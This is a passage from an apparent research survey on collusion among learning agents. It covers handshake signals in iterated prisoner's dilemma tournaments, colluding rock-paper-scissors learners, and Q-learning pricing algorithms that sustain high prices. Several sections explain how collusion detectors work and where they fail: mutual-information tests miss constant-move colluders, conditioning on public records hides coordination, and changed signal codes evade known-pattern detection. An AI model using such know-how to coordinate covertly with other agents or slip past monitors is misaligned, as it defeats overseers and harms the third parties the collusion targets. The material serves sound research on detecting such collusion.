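The master's opening, defect and then cooperate, identifies it because no other player in this tournament opens that way against a servant that has cooperated. Four of the five standard strategies start by cooperating, and the fifth never cooperates. The servant's signal, cooperating after a defection, is less specific because tit-for-two-tats and the unconditional cooperator do the same. Goodman points out that the master only needs to know that its opponent is one of these three, and in the example he analyses, the master plays the same way against the servant and tit-for-two-tats.

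Goodman found that partners never used a different signal or had the servant give the master's signal, although both were possible. He argues that the environment tied the signal to the role. The agents also play these opening moves against outsiders, and a wrong move there would make the later division of labour harder.

After one round, the master cannot tell the servant from the four standard strategies that also opened by cooperating, so its trained policy must make the same second move against all of them. If it defects throughout a six-round match with tit-for-tat, it wins by 10 points to 5. If it defects, cooperates once and then defects to the end, as in Goodman's example, it wins by 13 to 8. The signal does not hurt the master in that match, because the lead is the same and the prize is larger. Against the grudger, the same moves turn a 10–5 win into a 9–9 draw. The best opening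 therefore depends on the mixture of opponents, and Goodman's agents faced the same mixture in every run.

Goodman then tested whether agents from 20 independent training runs could collude with agents they had never met. Researchers have also applied this procedure, known as re-matching, to price-setting algorithms. Goodman reports that 85 per cent of the runs had "at least one subset of master/servant pair" that coordinated and won the tournament. Of those, 58 per cent of the pairs of runs "had both master/servant that could win the tournament", which presumably means that each run's master could win with the other run's servant. It is unclear whether the 85 per cent also refers to pairs of runs. If it does, about half of all pairs (0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49) worked in both directions. In two cases, three combinations won, and Goodman infers that at least one agent could take either role.

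Two moves allow only four sequences, so unrelated agents would sometimes share a handshake by chance, but chance would not explain why all the winning pairs used the same pattern and assigned the roles in the same way. Goodman's explanation is convincing for this set of opponents. Goodman does not report training some pairs against different opponents to see whether the signal changes, which would be a stronger test.

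### Partners who fail with strangers

Agents trained in separate runs often coordinate badly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this called joint-policy correlation. They train several pairs of agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, and then let every first player play with every second player. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs that did not, the proportional loss is

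(D − O) / D.

Lanctot and colleagues' main example is laser tag, in which two agents move around a small map, see only part of it, and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 on average, compared with 20.03 for agents that had not, a drop of 34.2 per cent. On the largest map, the average dropped from 20.15 to 5.71, or 71.7 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that independent learners overfit to the partner they trained with. Two other games on similar maps, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, showed almost no drop, presumably because they required little coordination.

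Several differences could explain why Goodman's agents did better with strangers. The five standard strategies were present in every run and gave each opening move a definite advantage or disadvantage. In laser tag, each agent had only its partner to adapt to, so different pairs could settle into different habits. Goodman's tables also covered nearly every possible history, including those an unfamiliar partner would produce. The laser-tag agents used neural networks that took in an image of their surroundings, and an unfamiliar partner could lead them into situations they had rarely or never seen. Their losses with unfamiliar partners grew as the maps became larger and each agent saw a smaller share of the map.

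The two tests also measure different things. Goodman counts a team's wins, while Lanctot and colleagues measure how much reward it loses. A team could play noticeably worse with a new partner and still win Goodman's tournament, so subtracting one set of percentages from the other would not give a meaningful result.

When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of policies rather than a single partner, the loss fell sharply, to 5.5 per cent on the smallest map and 15.0 per cent on the largest. Variety in training therefore seems to discourage habits that only one partner understands. This could make collusion harder, but agents trained with many partners may also find it easier to collude with strangers.

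### Searching for a known signal

A detector given the Southampton code could compare it with the opening moves of every match, allowing for a few errors. Even without the code, an organiser might notice many entries playing the same unusual seven moves whatever their opponents did. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* explains that the Southampton team chose code words as unlike competitors' expected moves as possible, so that its programs would not mistake other entries for partners. This also makes the signal easier to find. But if the designers change the code before the next tournament, a detector that has only the old code will miss the new one.

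Goodman's signal presents the opposite problem. The environment determines it, so an investigator could learn what to look for by training new agents under the same conditions, without access to the suspects. However, the signal is too common to prove collusion. Suspicious tit-for-tat, a standard strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent, also defects and then cooperates against any opponent that opens by cooperating. Goodman's tournament did not include this strategy. If it had, a detector looking for those two moves would have wrongly flagged it, and the learners might have had to develop a different signal.

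If the laser-tag results are typical, deep networks may develop habits shared only by agents from the same training run. An investigator who retrained the agents would then get a different signal from the one the suspects use. Re-matching agents with new partners can reveal that two agents depend on each other, but not whether they collude. The laser-tag partners lost reward when they were separated, even though they had no third party to harm, while many of Goodman's colluders continued to win with new partners.

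An investigator could instead look at what happens after the signal, such as whether a player keeps cooperating with one opponent that always defects but treats others differently. Slany and Kienreich found this pattern in the 2005 league for individual programs. Two low-ranked entries exchanged a few alternating moves with the winner, APavlov, and then cooperated while it defected, but they did not do the same for tit-for-tat. The two entries were also generous towards Slany and Kienreich's own program. Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged this, so they concluded that APavlov was probably innocent too. APavlov and their program both contained routines for escaping from cycles of retaliation, and these had apparently triggered a weakness in the two low-ranked entries. A program that really was colluding, which Slany and Kienreich had entered under an invented person's name, came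 fifth in another league that year, apparently without the organisers noticing.

Slany and Kienreich argue that recognising disguised collusion is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible set of programs. Their claim is about programs in general, but an examiner with access to Goodman's frozen Q-tables could check every history in a six-round match.

An examiner would learn most about such agents by forcing a deviation in the opening moves. Most tests for punishment interrupt established cooperation and look for retaliation. After the handshake, Goodman's servant cooperates whatever the master does, so such a test would find no threat. Southampton's ordinary members do react, because they defect if a supposed fellow member stops cooperating, but an examiner could mistake this protection against impostors for the punishment that holds a cartel together.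 If the examiner made the master cooperate in the first round, the servant should fail to recognise it and stop giving way. Comparing this match with an unaltered one would show that the servant's generosity depends on the signal, even if the examiner did not know the signal beforehand.

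## Rock-paper-scissors: two learners against a third, and a test of statistical dependence

Goodman's learners had to find their partner among the other players in a tournament. In *Winning at Any Cost*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021) chose the partners in advance and studied how two deep Q-networks could collude against a third. They used three-player rock-paper-scissors as a much simplified model of a market.

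| Moves | Points |
|---|---|
| All three the same, or all three different | 0 each |
| One player beats the other two | 2 for the winner, −1 for each loser |
| Two players beat the third | 0.5 for each winner, −1 for the loser |

The points in each game add up to zero, and if all three players choose at random, each averages zero. Two partners can push the third player's average below zero by never choosing the same move. If one partner plays rock and the other scissors, the third player gets half a point with rock, loses a point with scissors and gets nothing with paper, so choosing at random loses it a sixth of a point per game on average. Any other pair of different moves gives the same average. If both partners play rock, the third player gets nothing with rock, loses a point with scissors and wins two with paper, so choosing at random gains it a third of a point on average. The partners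 therefore do best by choosing different moves, which prevents the third player from winning two points.

### Training two cheaters

Each agent chose its move from a record of all three players' recent moves. Schlechtinger and colleagues trained each version 30 times, ten times at each of three learning rates. Each run had 100 episodes of 300 games. They called the partners "cheating" agents and the third player the "fair" agent. For each version with cheating agents, they did 15 more runs in which they replaced the fair agent with a player that chose at random.

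In the explicit version, one cheater sends its chosen move to the other before the other acts. The receiving network gets the move as an extra input and has to learn from its rewards how to use it. After about five episodes the cheaters were earning more on average, and for roughly the next 30 the fair agent rarely had a two-point win. By about episode 45, the average reward had returned to zero.

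Higher average earnings do not show that both cheaters benefited. Schlechtinger and colleagues describe a changed reward only for the implicit version, so in the explicit version each cheater presumably trained on its own points. A receiver trained that way should learn to beat the sender. If the sender plays rock, for example, the receiver earns most with paper. Against a third player choosing at random, the receiver then gains 5/6 of a point per game on average, the sender loses 2/3 and the third player loses the usual 1/6. The two cheaters never play the same move and their combined score rises, but this isn't collusion by Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, because the sender is worse off.

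In the implicit version, the cheaters exchange no messages. Each receives the negative of the fair agent's reward, which equals the pair's combined points because the game is zero-sum. Schlechtinger and colleagues then simplified this shared reward to 1 when the fair agent loses or ties and −1 when it wins. This may have removed much of the incentive to coordinate. If a win that the fair agent shares with one cheater counts as a win, a fair agent that plays at random has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the cheaters play, so their expected reward is the same whether or not their moves match. Against such an opponent, the cheaters gain by playing different moves from each other only if the −1 applies solely to two-point wins.

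The implicit cheaters also pulled ahead after about five episodes, most clearly between episodes 20 and 40, and then fell back to an average of zero. The effect was weaker against a random opponent. The opponent's median result stayed at zero over the first 40 episodes, as it would in a fair game. It would have lost about 50 points per episode if the partners had never matched.

In a few runs, the cheaters kept their advantage to the end. One of them repeated a single move from episode 22 onwards and the other played the move that loses to it, such as scissors against rock. Schlechtinger and colleagues mention these runs alongside the random opponent. The advantage depends on the opponent failing to adapt, because in the example, an opponent that noticed the pattern could also play rock and gain half a point every game.

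The implicit version is fragile because the cheaters know nothing that the fair agent cannot also observe. To be certain of playing different moves, they have to use the public record to divide the three moves between them, which leaves at least one of them with a single possible move. A fair agent that has learned their habits can then earn at least an eighth of a point per game, however the other cheater mixes its moves. A private message solves this problem only if the sender chooses its move unpredictably, and a trained Q-network normally picks the move with the highest estimated value. That may be why the explicit version faded as well.

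### What the designers supplied

Schlechtinger and colleagues present their results as evidence that agents can cooperate tacitly without explicit training to do so. This is only partly true of the cheaters. The experimenters chose the partners. In the implicit version they also rewarded both partners for the fair agent's failures, and in the explicit version they built the communication channel. The agents did discover how to use these, including a message with no assigned meaning. Because of the shared reward, the implicit pair is closer to the poker colluders, whose payoffs included their partner's winnings, than to two sellers that each train on their own profit.

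In another version, none of the three learners was assigned to cheat. Schlechtinger and colleagues divide its training into three stages. At first the agents played more or less at random. After about five episodes, one of them did well with a lucky move, and the agents tended to repeat single moves even when better ones were available. From episode 40 the average reward was zero. In some runs one agent then kept to one move while the other two mostly alternated between two moves. In other runs play looked random but contained repeating patterns.

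Schlechtinger and colleagues call the last stage collusive because the agents avoid losses in the long run. They suggest that the episodes leading up to it could serve as a signalling process, and that a monitor might learn to recognise collusion in its early stages. The patterns here emerged without anyone training the agents to coordinate. But three random players would also average zero, and no outsider loses from the arrangement in this version. A monitor that recognised these stages would detect patterned play, which may be unrelated to collusion.

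### Measuring dependence

When two players avoid each other's moves, knowing one player's move helps to predict the other's. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use this as a sign of collusion. They measure it by mutual information, which for two players' moves X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

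The sum runs over the nine combinations of moves. The probability p(x, y) is how often a combination occurs, and p(x) p(y) is how often it would occur if the two players chose independently. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the equivalent form H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

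If both players choose independently and uniformly, each combination has probability 1/9, every ratio is 1, and the mutual information is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If they never match but play the other six combinations equally often, each of those has probability 1/6. The ratio is then (1/6) / (1/9) = 1.5, and the mutual information is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. If they always match and use all three moves equally often, each matching combination has probability 1/3, the ratio is 3, and the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

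The last column of the following table applies Schlechtinger and colleagues' points to the same cases.

| How the two partners play | Mutual information (bits) | Average points for a third player choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Independently and uniformly | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformly, never matching | 0.58 | −1/6 |
| Uniformly, always matching | 1.58 | +1/3 |
| One always rock, the other always scissors | 0 | −1/6 |

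Mutual information does not measure harm to the third player. The partners who always match have the highest mutual information, yet they are giving points away. The two pairs that do equal harm to the third player have different mutual information. An investigator who finds dependence still has to establish who gained from it, which the collusion table from the poker experiment was designed to show. Some systems would also have high mutual information for legitimate reasons. For example, the 2020 framework adds mutual information between actions to the training objective so that teams learn to coordinate.

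Bonjour and colleagues report that their method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it successfully to poker, where players act in turn and hide their cards. The method needs no value function or list of suspicious moves, so an investigator can apply it to a game without first solving the game. They presumably varied the level of collusion by using colluders whose coordination they could set. If so, the results are better evidence about hand-crafted collusion than about collusion that agents learn from their own rewards.

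Weak collusion is also much harder to measure than strong collusion. Partners who match in a quarter of games, instead of the third expected by chance, take 1/24 of a point per game from a random opponent. That is a quarter of the maximum gain, but their mutual information is only 0.024 bits, about 4 per cent of the value for partners who never match. A short record would not reveal this, because even two independent random players have an estimated mutual information of about 0.03 bits on average over 100 games, as some combinations occur more often than others by chance.

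### Honest players who score above zero

Suppose the third player cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and two strangers each notice the pattern. Both will play the winning move every time, so their moves always match and share 1.58 bits of mutual information, far more than the moves of cheaters who never match. Neither stranger needs to know that the other has noticed the pattern. Any public event that both players have reason to react to can make their moves dependent in this way. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple example in which two agents' actions depend on their own positions and on a common random variable. The common variable makes the actions correlated although neither agent influences the other.

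The remedy is to measure dependence separately for each value of the public event, Z, and average the results:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) I(X; Y | Z = z).

Once the investigator conditions on the third player's position in its cycle, each stranger's move is certain, so the conditional mutual information is zero. The same correction works for the alternating players in the version without cheaters. Two players who each switch between two moves in every round share one bit of mutual information, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Conditioning on the previous round's moves removes it.

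However, conditioning on the whole public record could hide collusion. In the implicit version, the cheaters' policies use only that record. If the policies are frozen, the two cheaters choose independently given the record, so their conditional mutual information is exactly zero even when they coordinate perfectly. Only a private message or a shared secret source of randomness would leave any dependence. The investigator therefore has to choose which events to condition on. Conditioning on the third player's moves but not on the partners' own past moves would leave much of the coordination visible, but it would also leave dependence caused by honest reactions to a rival.

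In poker, honest players constantly react to each other. A player who folds after someone else's raise creates dependence between their actions, so a high score means little without figures for honest players in the same betting situation. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) argues more broadly that detectors that read joint actions, messages or activations may flag innocent exchanges, because the signals they rely on can be present without any partner acting on them. For agents that send messages, he instead proposes putting an uninvolved agent in the partner's seat and comparing its reaction with the partner's when the message is reworded. In Schlechtinger and colleagues' explicit version, an examiner could simply change the transmitted move and check whether the receiver's choice changes.

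### Colluders who score zero

If a player always makes the same move, its mutual information with any other player is zero, because its move is already certain. The few pairs of implicit cheaters that kept their advantage played this way, so mutual information misses the most durable collusion in the experiment. Random exploration wouldn't reveal it, because each agent explores independently of the other. Sellers that hold their prices constant at a high level would also have zero mutual information.

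The learning process may show dependence even when the result does not. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between bandit learners, which track the average reward of each action and know nothing about the rival. Suppose two of them, with the payoffs from the earlier pricing example, always try the same price at the same time. Each earns 3 whenever it prices high and 1 whenever it prices low, so the high price looks better and both settle on it. Had they explored independently, the low price would have looked better. Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic learners always end up at the high price, and that learners that keep exploring at a constant ε-greedy rate never do in the long run. Learners whose exploration gradually stops sometimes do.

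Mutual information between two such learners would be high while they explored in step and would fall towards zero as they settled. An observer would therefore detect dependence if they watched from the start of training, but not if they arrived after it. Even the dependence seen during training would be between learners that had no knowledge of each other and no threat keeping them coordinated.

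If one partner always plays rock and the other always plays scissors, the record is the same whether or not each would punish the other for deviating. No statistic computed from that record can distinguish the two cases, including conditional mutual information and comparisons between consecutive rounds. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses conditional mutual information to measure whether one agent influences another, but its definition relies on interventions that give every action some chance of occurring.

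An investigator can also offer the players a different game, such as the one Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) propose in *Deviate or Not*, in which a player may give up 1 point so that another receives 2. A player acting alone should refuse, but partners who pool their rewards should accept because together they gain 1 point. By combining many such offers and halving the list of possible partners each round, the investigator can identify every coalition among n players in about log₂ n + 2 rounds, or 12 rounds for 1,000 players. But Xu and colleagues assume that partners share their rewards and work out the best joint response to whatever game they face. A frozen network that has only learned rock-paper-scissors has no policy for the new game, and sellers that each maximise their own profit would refuse the offer even if they had learned to keep prices high together.

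## Q-learning price setters: how two learners reach high prices

The implicit cheaters in rock-paper-scissors shared a reward, so neither had a reason to betray the other, whereas competing sellers can each win customers by undercutting. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms choosing how much to produce kept output below the Nash level, which raises prices. But output fell even further when the learners had no memory and optimized only current profit, so the threat of punishment could not explain the low output. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore examined the strategies that pricing algorithms learn as well as the prices they reach. Their simulated market has become the standard one for this research.

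### The market and the temptation to undercut

Two firms each sell their own version of a product, and each customer buys from one of them or not at all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, replicated the experiment and give its formulas. The first firm's sales q₁ and profit π₁ at prices p₁ and p₂ are

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [ exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

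π₁ = (p₁ − c) q₁.

Here a = 2 is the quality of each product, c = 1 is the cost of making one unit, and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes, and the firm with the lower price takes all the sales.

If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925, the first exponential is exp(0.3) = 1.35, so each firm sells 1.35 / (1.35 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.365 units and earns 0.925 × 0.365, or about 0.337. The Nash price is 1.473. The same formulas give the other profits in the table.

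| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price, 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| The first undercuts to 1.662, the second stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

A price of 1.662 is the most profitable one-round undercut. It raises the first firm's profit by 22 per cent and leaves the second worse off than under competition. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price for ever, undercutting does not pay as long as the discount factor δ is at least

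(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2230) = 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so collusion was clearly possible. Whether two learning programs would find it was another matter.

### How the firms learned

Each firm chose from 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a Q-table with 3,375 entries. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, the learning rate was 0.15 and the probability of choosing a random price in round t was exp(−βt), with β = 0.000004. That probability fell from 100 per cent at the start to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million. Neither firm had the demand formula, and each firm's only reward was its own profit.

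Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. They counted a session as finished once neither firm's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how long the firms explored.

The average profit gain was 85 per cent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded. Profit gains of this size can make prices seem closer to the monopoly level than they are, because profit changes little near its peak. If both firms charge 1.78, a common result, they get 87 per cent of the possible profit gain from two-thirds of the possible price increase. This is largely why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a collusion index of 0.67 for their replication.

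The two firms settled on the same constant price in 28 per cent of sessions and on different constant prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, prices moved in cycles, usually of two rounds. In about half of the sessions, each firm was playing a best response to the other at the prices they actually charged. Calvano and colleagues calculated that the average firm lost only 0.2 per cent of its discounted profit by not playing a best response.

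Two controls addressed the problem with Waltman and Kaymak's result. The first removed the firms' memory, and the profit gain was small. The second lowered the discount factor, and the gain fell to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35, just below the threshold for the trigger strategy. Rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. The gain rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. These learners priced roughly competitively when competition was the only equilibrium, so the high prices in the main experiment are hard to dismiss as a general failure to learn.

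### The forced price cut

To find out why firms did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues took a trained pair and forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, usually to the price that would earn it the most in that round. From the next round on, both firms followed their learned policies again.

Suppose both learners had been charging 1.78. The best one-round cut is to about 1.60, which raises the undercutter's profit from 0.322 to 0.354. In the next round, the rival cuts its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, and the undercutter also prices low, on average just above its rival. If both charge 1.54, each earns about 0.250. The undercutter then loses 0.072 in that round, more than the 0.032 it gained from the cut. Prices then climb back, in most cases reaching their old level after five to seven rounds. Across all sessions, the forced cut was unprofitable more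 than 95 per cent of the time.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment, partly because cutting the price was unprofitable. They also note that the undercutter kept its price low as soon as it was free to choose, even though its rival's last price had still been high, apparently in anticipation of the price war. After a very small forced cut, both firms then charged even less than the forced price, which a simple drift back to the resting point would not obviously explain. Firms also earned more in settings where they responded to cuts more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76.

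The learned policies were milder than the textbook trigger strategy, which never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that under that strategy, one firm would sooner or later have cut its price while exploring during training, and both would then have been stuck at low prices. With so much experimentation, only policies that restore high prices after such a cut can last.

The size of the rival's response proves little by itself. Against a price of 1.60, a firm that cared only about the current round would charge about 1.53, almost exactly what the learners charged. Unlike such a firm, the learners charged 1.78 beforehand and returned to it afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, but they deny that it deters undercutting.

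### More firms, more prices and less certainty

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, smaller and larger shocks | 80% and 70% |
| An extra firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

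Some of these declines reflect poorer learning. Adding a third firm increases the Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and adding a fourth increases it to about 760,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore for longer, the profit gain rose to almost 75 per cent. Punishments among three or four firms tended to be harsher and last longer than those between two.

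Random entry weakened collusion the most. Fewer than 10 per cent of sessions reached an equilibrium, punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable. Prices were still well above the competitive level, but in many of these sessions there is no evidence that the threat of punishment kept them there.

In all these markets, firms saw each other's past prices exactly. In 2021 the same four economists studied Q-learners that chose quantities, faced random changes in demand and could not observe each other's output. A low market price could then mean either that the rival had produced too much or that demand was weak. They found that the learners could still collude despite this uncertainty.

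### A million rounds

With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds ahead has a weight of 0.6 per cent, and profit 850,000 rounds ahead has practically none. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, therefore objects that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. If prices changed once an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years.

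Calvano and colleagues had already discussed the slowness of learning in 2020, noting that profits start to rise long before the policies settle and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them. But simulated training helps only if the algorithms can collude with rivals they have not met. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-matching firms from different sessions, with exploration switched off and learning left on. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. In this respect, the firms were more like the laser-tag agents than Goodman's masters and servants. The new pairs then relearned to keep prices high in less than a tenth of the original time, although they settled at a slightly lower level.

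Learning is also slow partly because the algorithm updates its table one entry at a time and learns nothing about neighbouring prices. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that neural-network learners can reach collusive outcomes in the same market within 50,000 rounds, though only in some runs.

### Firms that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, each keeping its price fixed while the other moved. Their products were identical, so the lower-priced firm sold to everyone, and firms with equal prices split the market. Each learner saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices between 0 and 1, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, the firms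 found the price that maximised their joint profit.

Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs. The firms undercut each other for several rounds before prices returned to the monopoly level, and the firm that cut first lost money overall. Averaged across runs, the recovery looks gradual, as it does in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. But in each of Klein's runs the price jumped back in a single step, and the average is smooth only because the jumps came at different times. An examiner who looks only at averages could therefore misjudge the strategy. Calvano and colleagues checked the spread of responses across sessions and found that the gradual recovery in their experiment was not an artefact of averaging.

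With 25 possible prices, hardly any of Klein's runs ended in equilibrium. The firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the cycle began again. The same firm always made the costly jump, while the other waited and earned more. Customers still paid more on average than under the competitive benchmark. This is hard to call collusion by Harrington's definition, since one of the firms could usually have done better by changing its policy.

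### Firms that ignore their rivals

High prices can also arise between learners that could not punish anyone. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic collusion*, simulate two firms whose algorithms ignore the rival's price altogether. Each firm sets its price with a bandit algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its basic version, the algorithm always picks the price with the highest value of

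average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played and n is how often the firm has tried that price. The second term favours prices that the firm has seldom tried.

When a firm charges p and its rival charges p′, the firm's true demand is 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′. The Nash price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. In each round, the firm observes its profit plus random noise. After two million rounds, firms charged about 0.4 on average when there was a lot of noise and about 0.8 when there was little.

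The difference comes from when the firms experiment. Two UCB algorithms that receive clear, similar results tend to try the same prices at the same time. If the rival's price always equals the firm's own, demand appears to be 0.48 − 0.3p, which is a third as sensitive to price as it really is, so profit seems to peak at p = 0.8. If the rival had stayed at 0.4, the firm would have seen demand of 0.72 − 0.9p and found its best price at 0.4. Noise makes the two firms' experiments diverge. The firms' long-run prices were within one cent of each other in 69 per cent of simulations in the least noisy markets and 3 per cent in the noisiest.

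Hansen and colleagues confirmed this explanation in two ways. At every noise level, prices were competitive when both firms explored at random under the ε-greedy rule, and reached the monopoly level when one firm matched the other's price. Douglas and colleagues' bandits had the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma.

It is unclear how easily this happens outside simulations. Klein notes that an older learning rule also produced high prices through correlated experiments, but that the effect broke down after minor changes to the payoffs. He suggests that UCB may be similarly fragile. But *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that a little randomness in how UCB breaks ties may not be enough to prevent high prices. A frozen learner of this kind never observes a forced price cut, so it cannot respond to one, and the test would correctly show no punishment.

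### What a learner updates

An ordinary Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it charged, so a firm that prices high learns nothing about what it could have earned by undercutting. In what Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call synchronous updating, the learner also updates the entries for its other prices, using an economic model of the market to work out what they would have earned. Such a learner would soon escape the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe, in which firms never discover that undercutting is profitable.

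As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise the main result, synchronous updating brings prices down to the competitive level when agents care only about current profit. In that case, high prices came from what the learner had failed to evaluate. The result is less informative about Calvano and colleagues' firms, which also take future rounds into account. Such a firm might know exactly what it would gain by undercutting today and still hold back because it had learned to expect a price war tomorrow.

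Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the disagreement stems from how the algorithms explore. They maintain that ordinary Q-learners learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. Learners can also explore mechanically if their tables start with very high values. Each price the firm tries then does worse than its starting value, so the firm tries another without any random choice. In their 2020 experiments, learners that explored only in this way colluded almost perfectly and reached the highest prices, but Calvano and colleagues now regard high prices that result from such optimistic starting values as spurious.

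### Which policies can last

Simulations show where particular learners ended up, but they cannot rule out a different outcome in another market. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) derives mathematically where actor-critic algorithms, the family that includes soft actor-critic, can settle. As their updates become smaller over time, their average movement follows a differential equation. In the paper's main case, if learning converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

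The equilibrium must also be stable, meaning that if both firms' policies are moved slightly away from it, further learning shrinks the difference. The learners then have a positive probability of ending up there. They will not end up at an equilibrium where learning magnifies the difference. Stability can be checked by approximating the equation near the equilibrium with a linear one and calculating its eigenvalues, which determine whether small differences grow or shrink. The equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

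Possnig applies this to firms that choose quantities and face random market prices. When the firms observe only the last price, whether they can learn the ordinary Nash outcome depends on how strongly each would adjust its quantity to the other's in a single round. In common textbook markets, the Nash outcome is stable and they can learn it. Possnig then adds a signal that switches between two values, with a probability that depends on its current value and the firms' quantities. If that probability is sensitive enough to the quantities, the Nash outcome becomes unstable, even in a market where it was stable before. Under further conditions, a collusive equilibrium is stable instead, in which firms produce low quantities after one value of the signal and high, punishing quantities after the other. In a simulation, learners that started near the Nash outcome ended up close to the collusive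 one.

This generalises Calvano and colleagues' memory control. Firms without memory cannot learn to punish, but giving firms more information can make competition impossible to learn. Possnig suggests that a regulator who knows the firms' profits, the demand they face and the data their algorithms observe could calculate whether the algorithms can learn a given equilibrium. However, the proofs do not cover Calvano and colleagues' ε-greedy tables, and Frick points out that they do not extend to large neural networks with randomised policies either.

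## Are the learned price wars threats? Comparing trained policies with hand-built ones

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the price wars in Calvano and colleagues' experiment are not threats, although they look like them. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million rounds each and froze the policies. Each firm's price then depends only on the two prices of the previous round, so anyone who has both firms' policies can work out exactly what the firms would do from any starting point.

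### Why prices come back

With frozen policies, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices always leads to the same next pair. Some pair must eventually recur, so the firms end up repeating a loop, which may be a single pair of constant prices. This loop is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of firms, all 225 starting points led to a single attractor, so these firms always return to their usual prices, whatever moved them away.

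To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled another 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced price cut.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Starting points that lead to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned after the cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
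| Average rounds until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Prices recovered in 70 per cent of trials with random tables, which contain no threats. Many of these pairs returned to fairly high prices because the available prices average 1.70, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Training made the recovery faster and almost certain, but a recovery alone is weak evidence of why the firms behave as they do.

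When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one firm up to the monopoly price, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from a usual level of 1.78 to about 1.51. Both prices then recovered much as they do after a cut. A firm that retaliated only against undercutting would not have reacted to the price rise. Ordinary competition does not explain the reaction either, since the most profitable response to the raised price was about 1.66.

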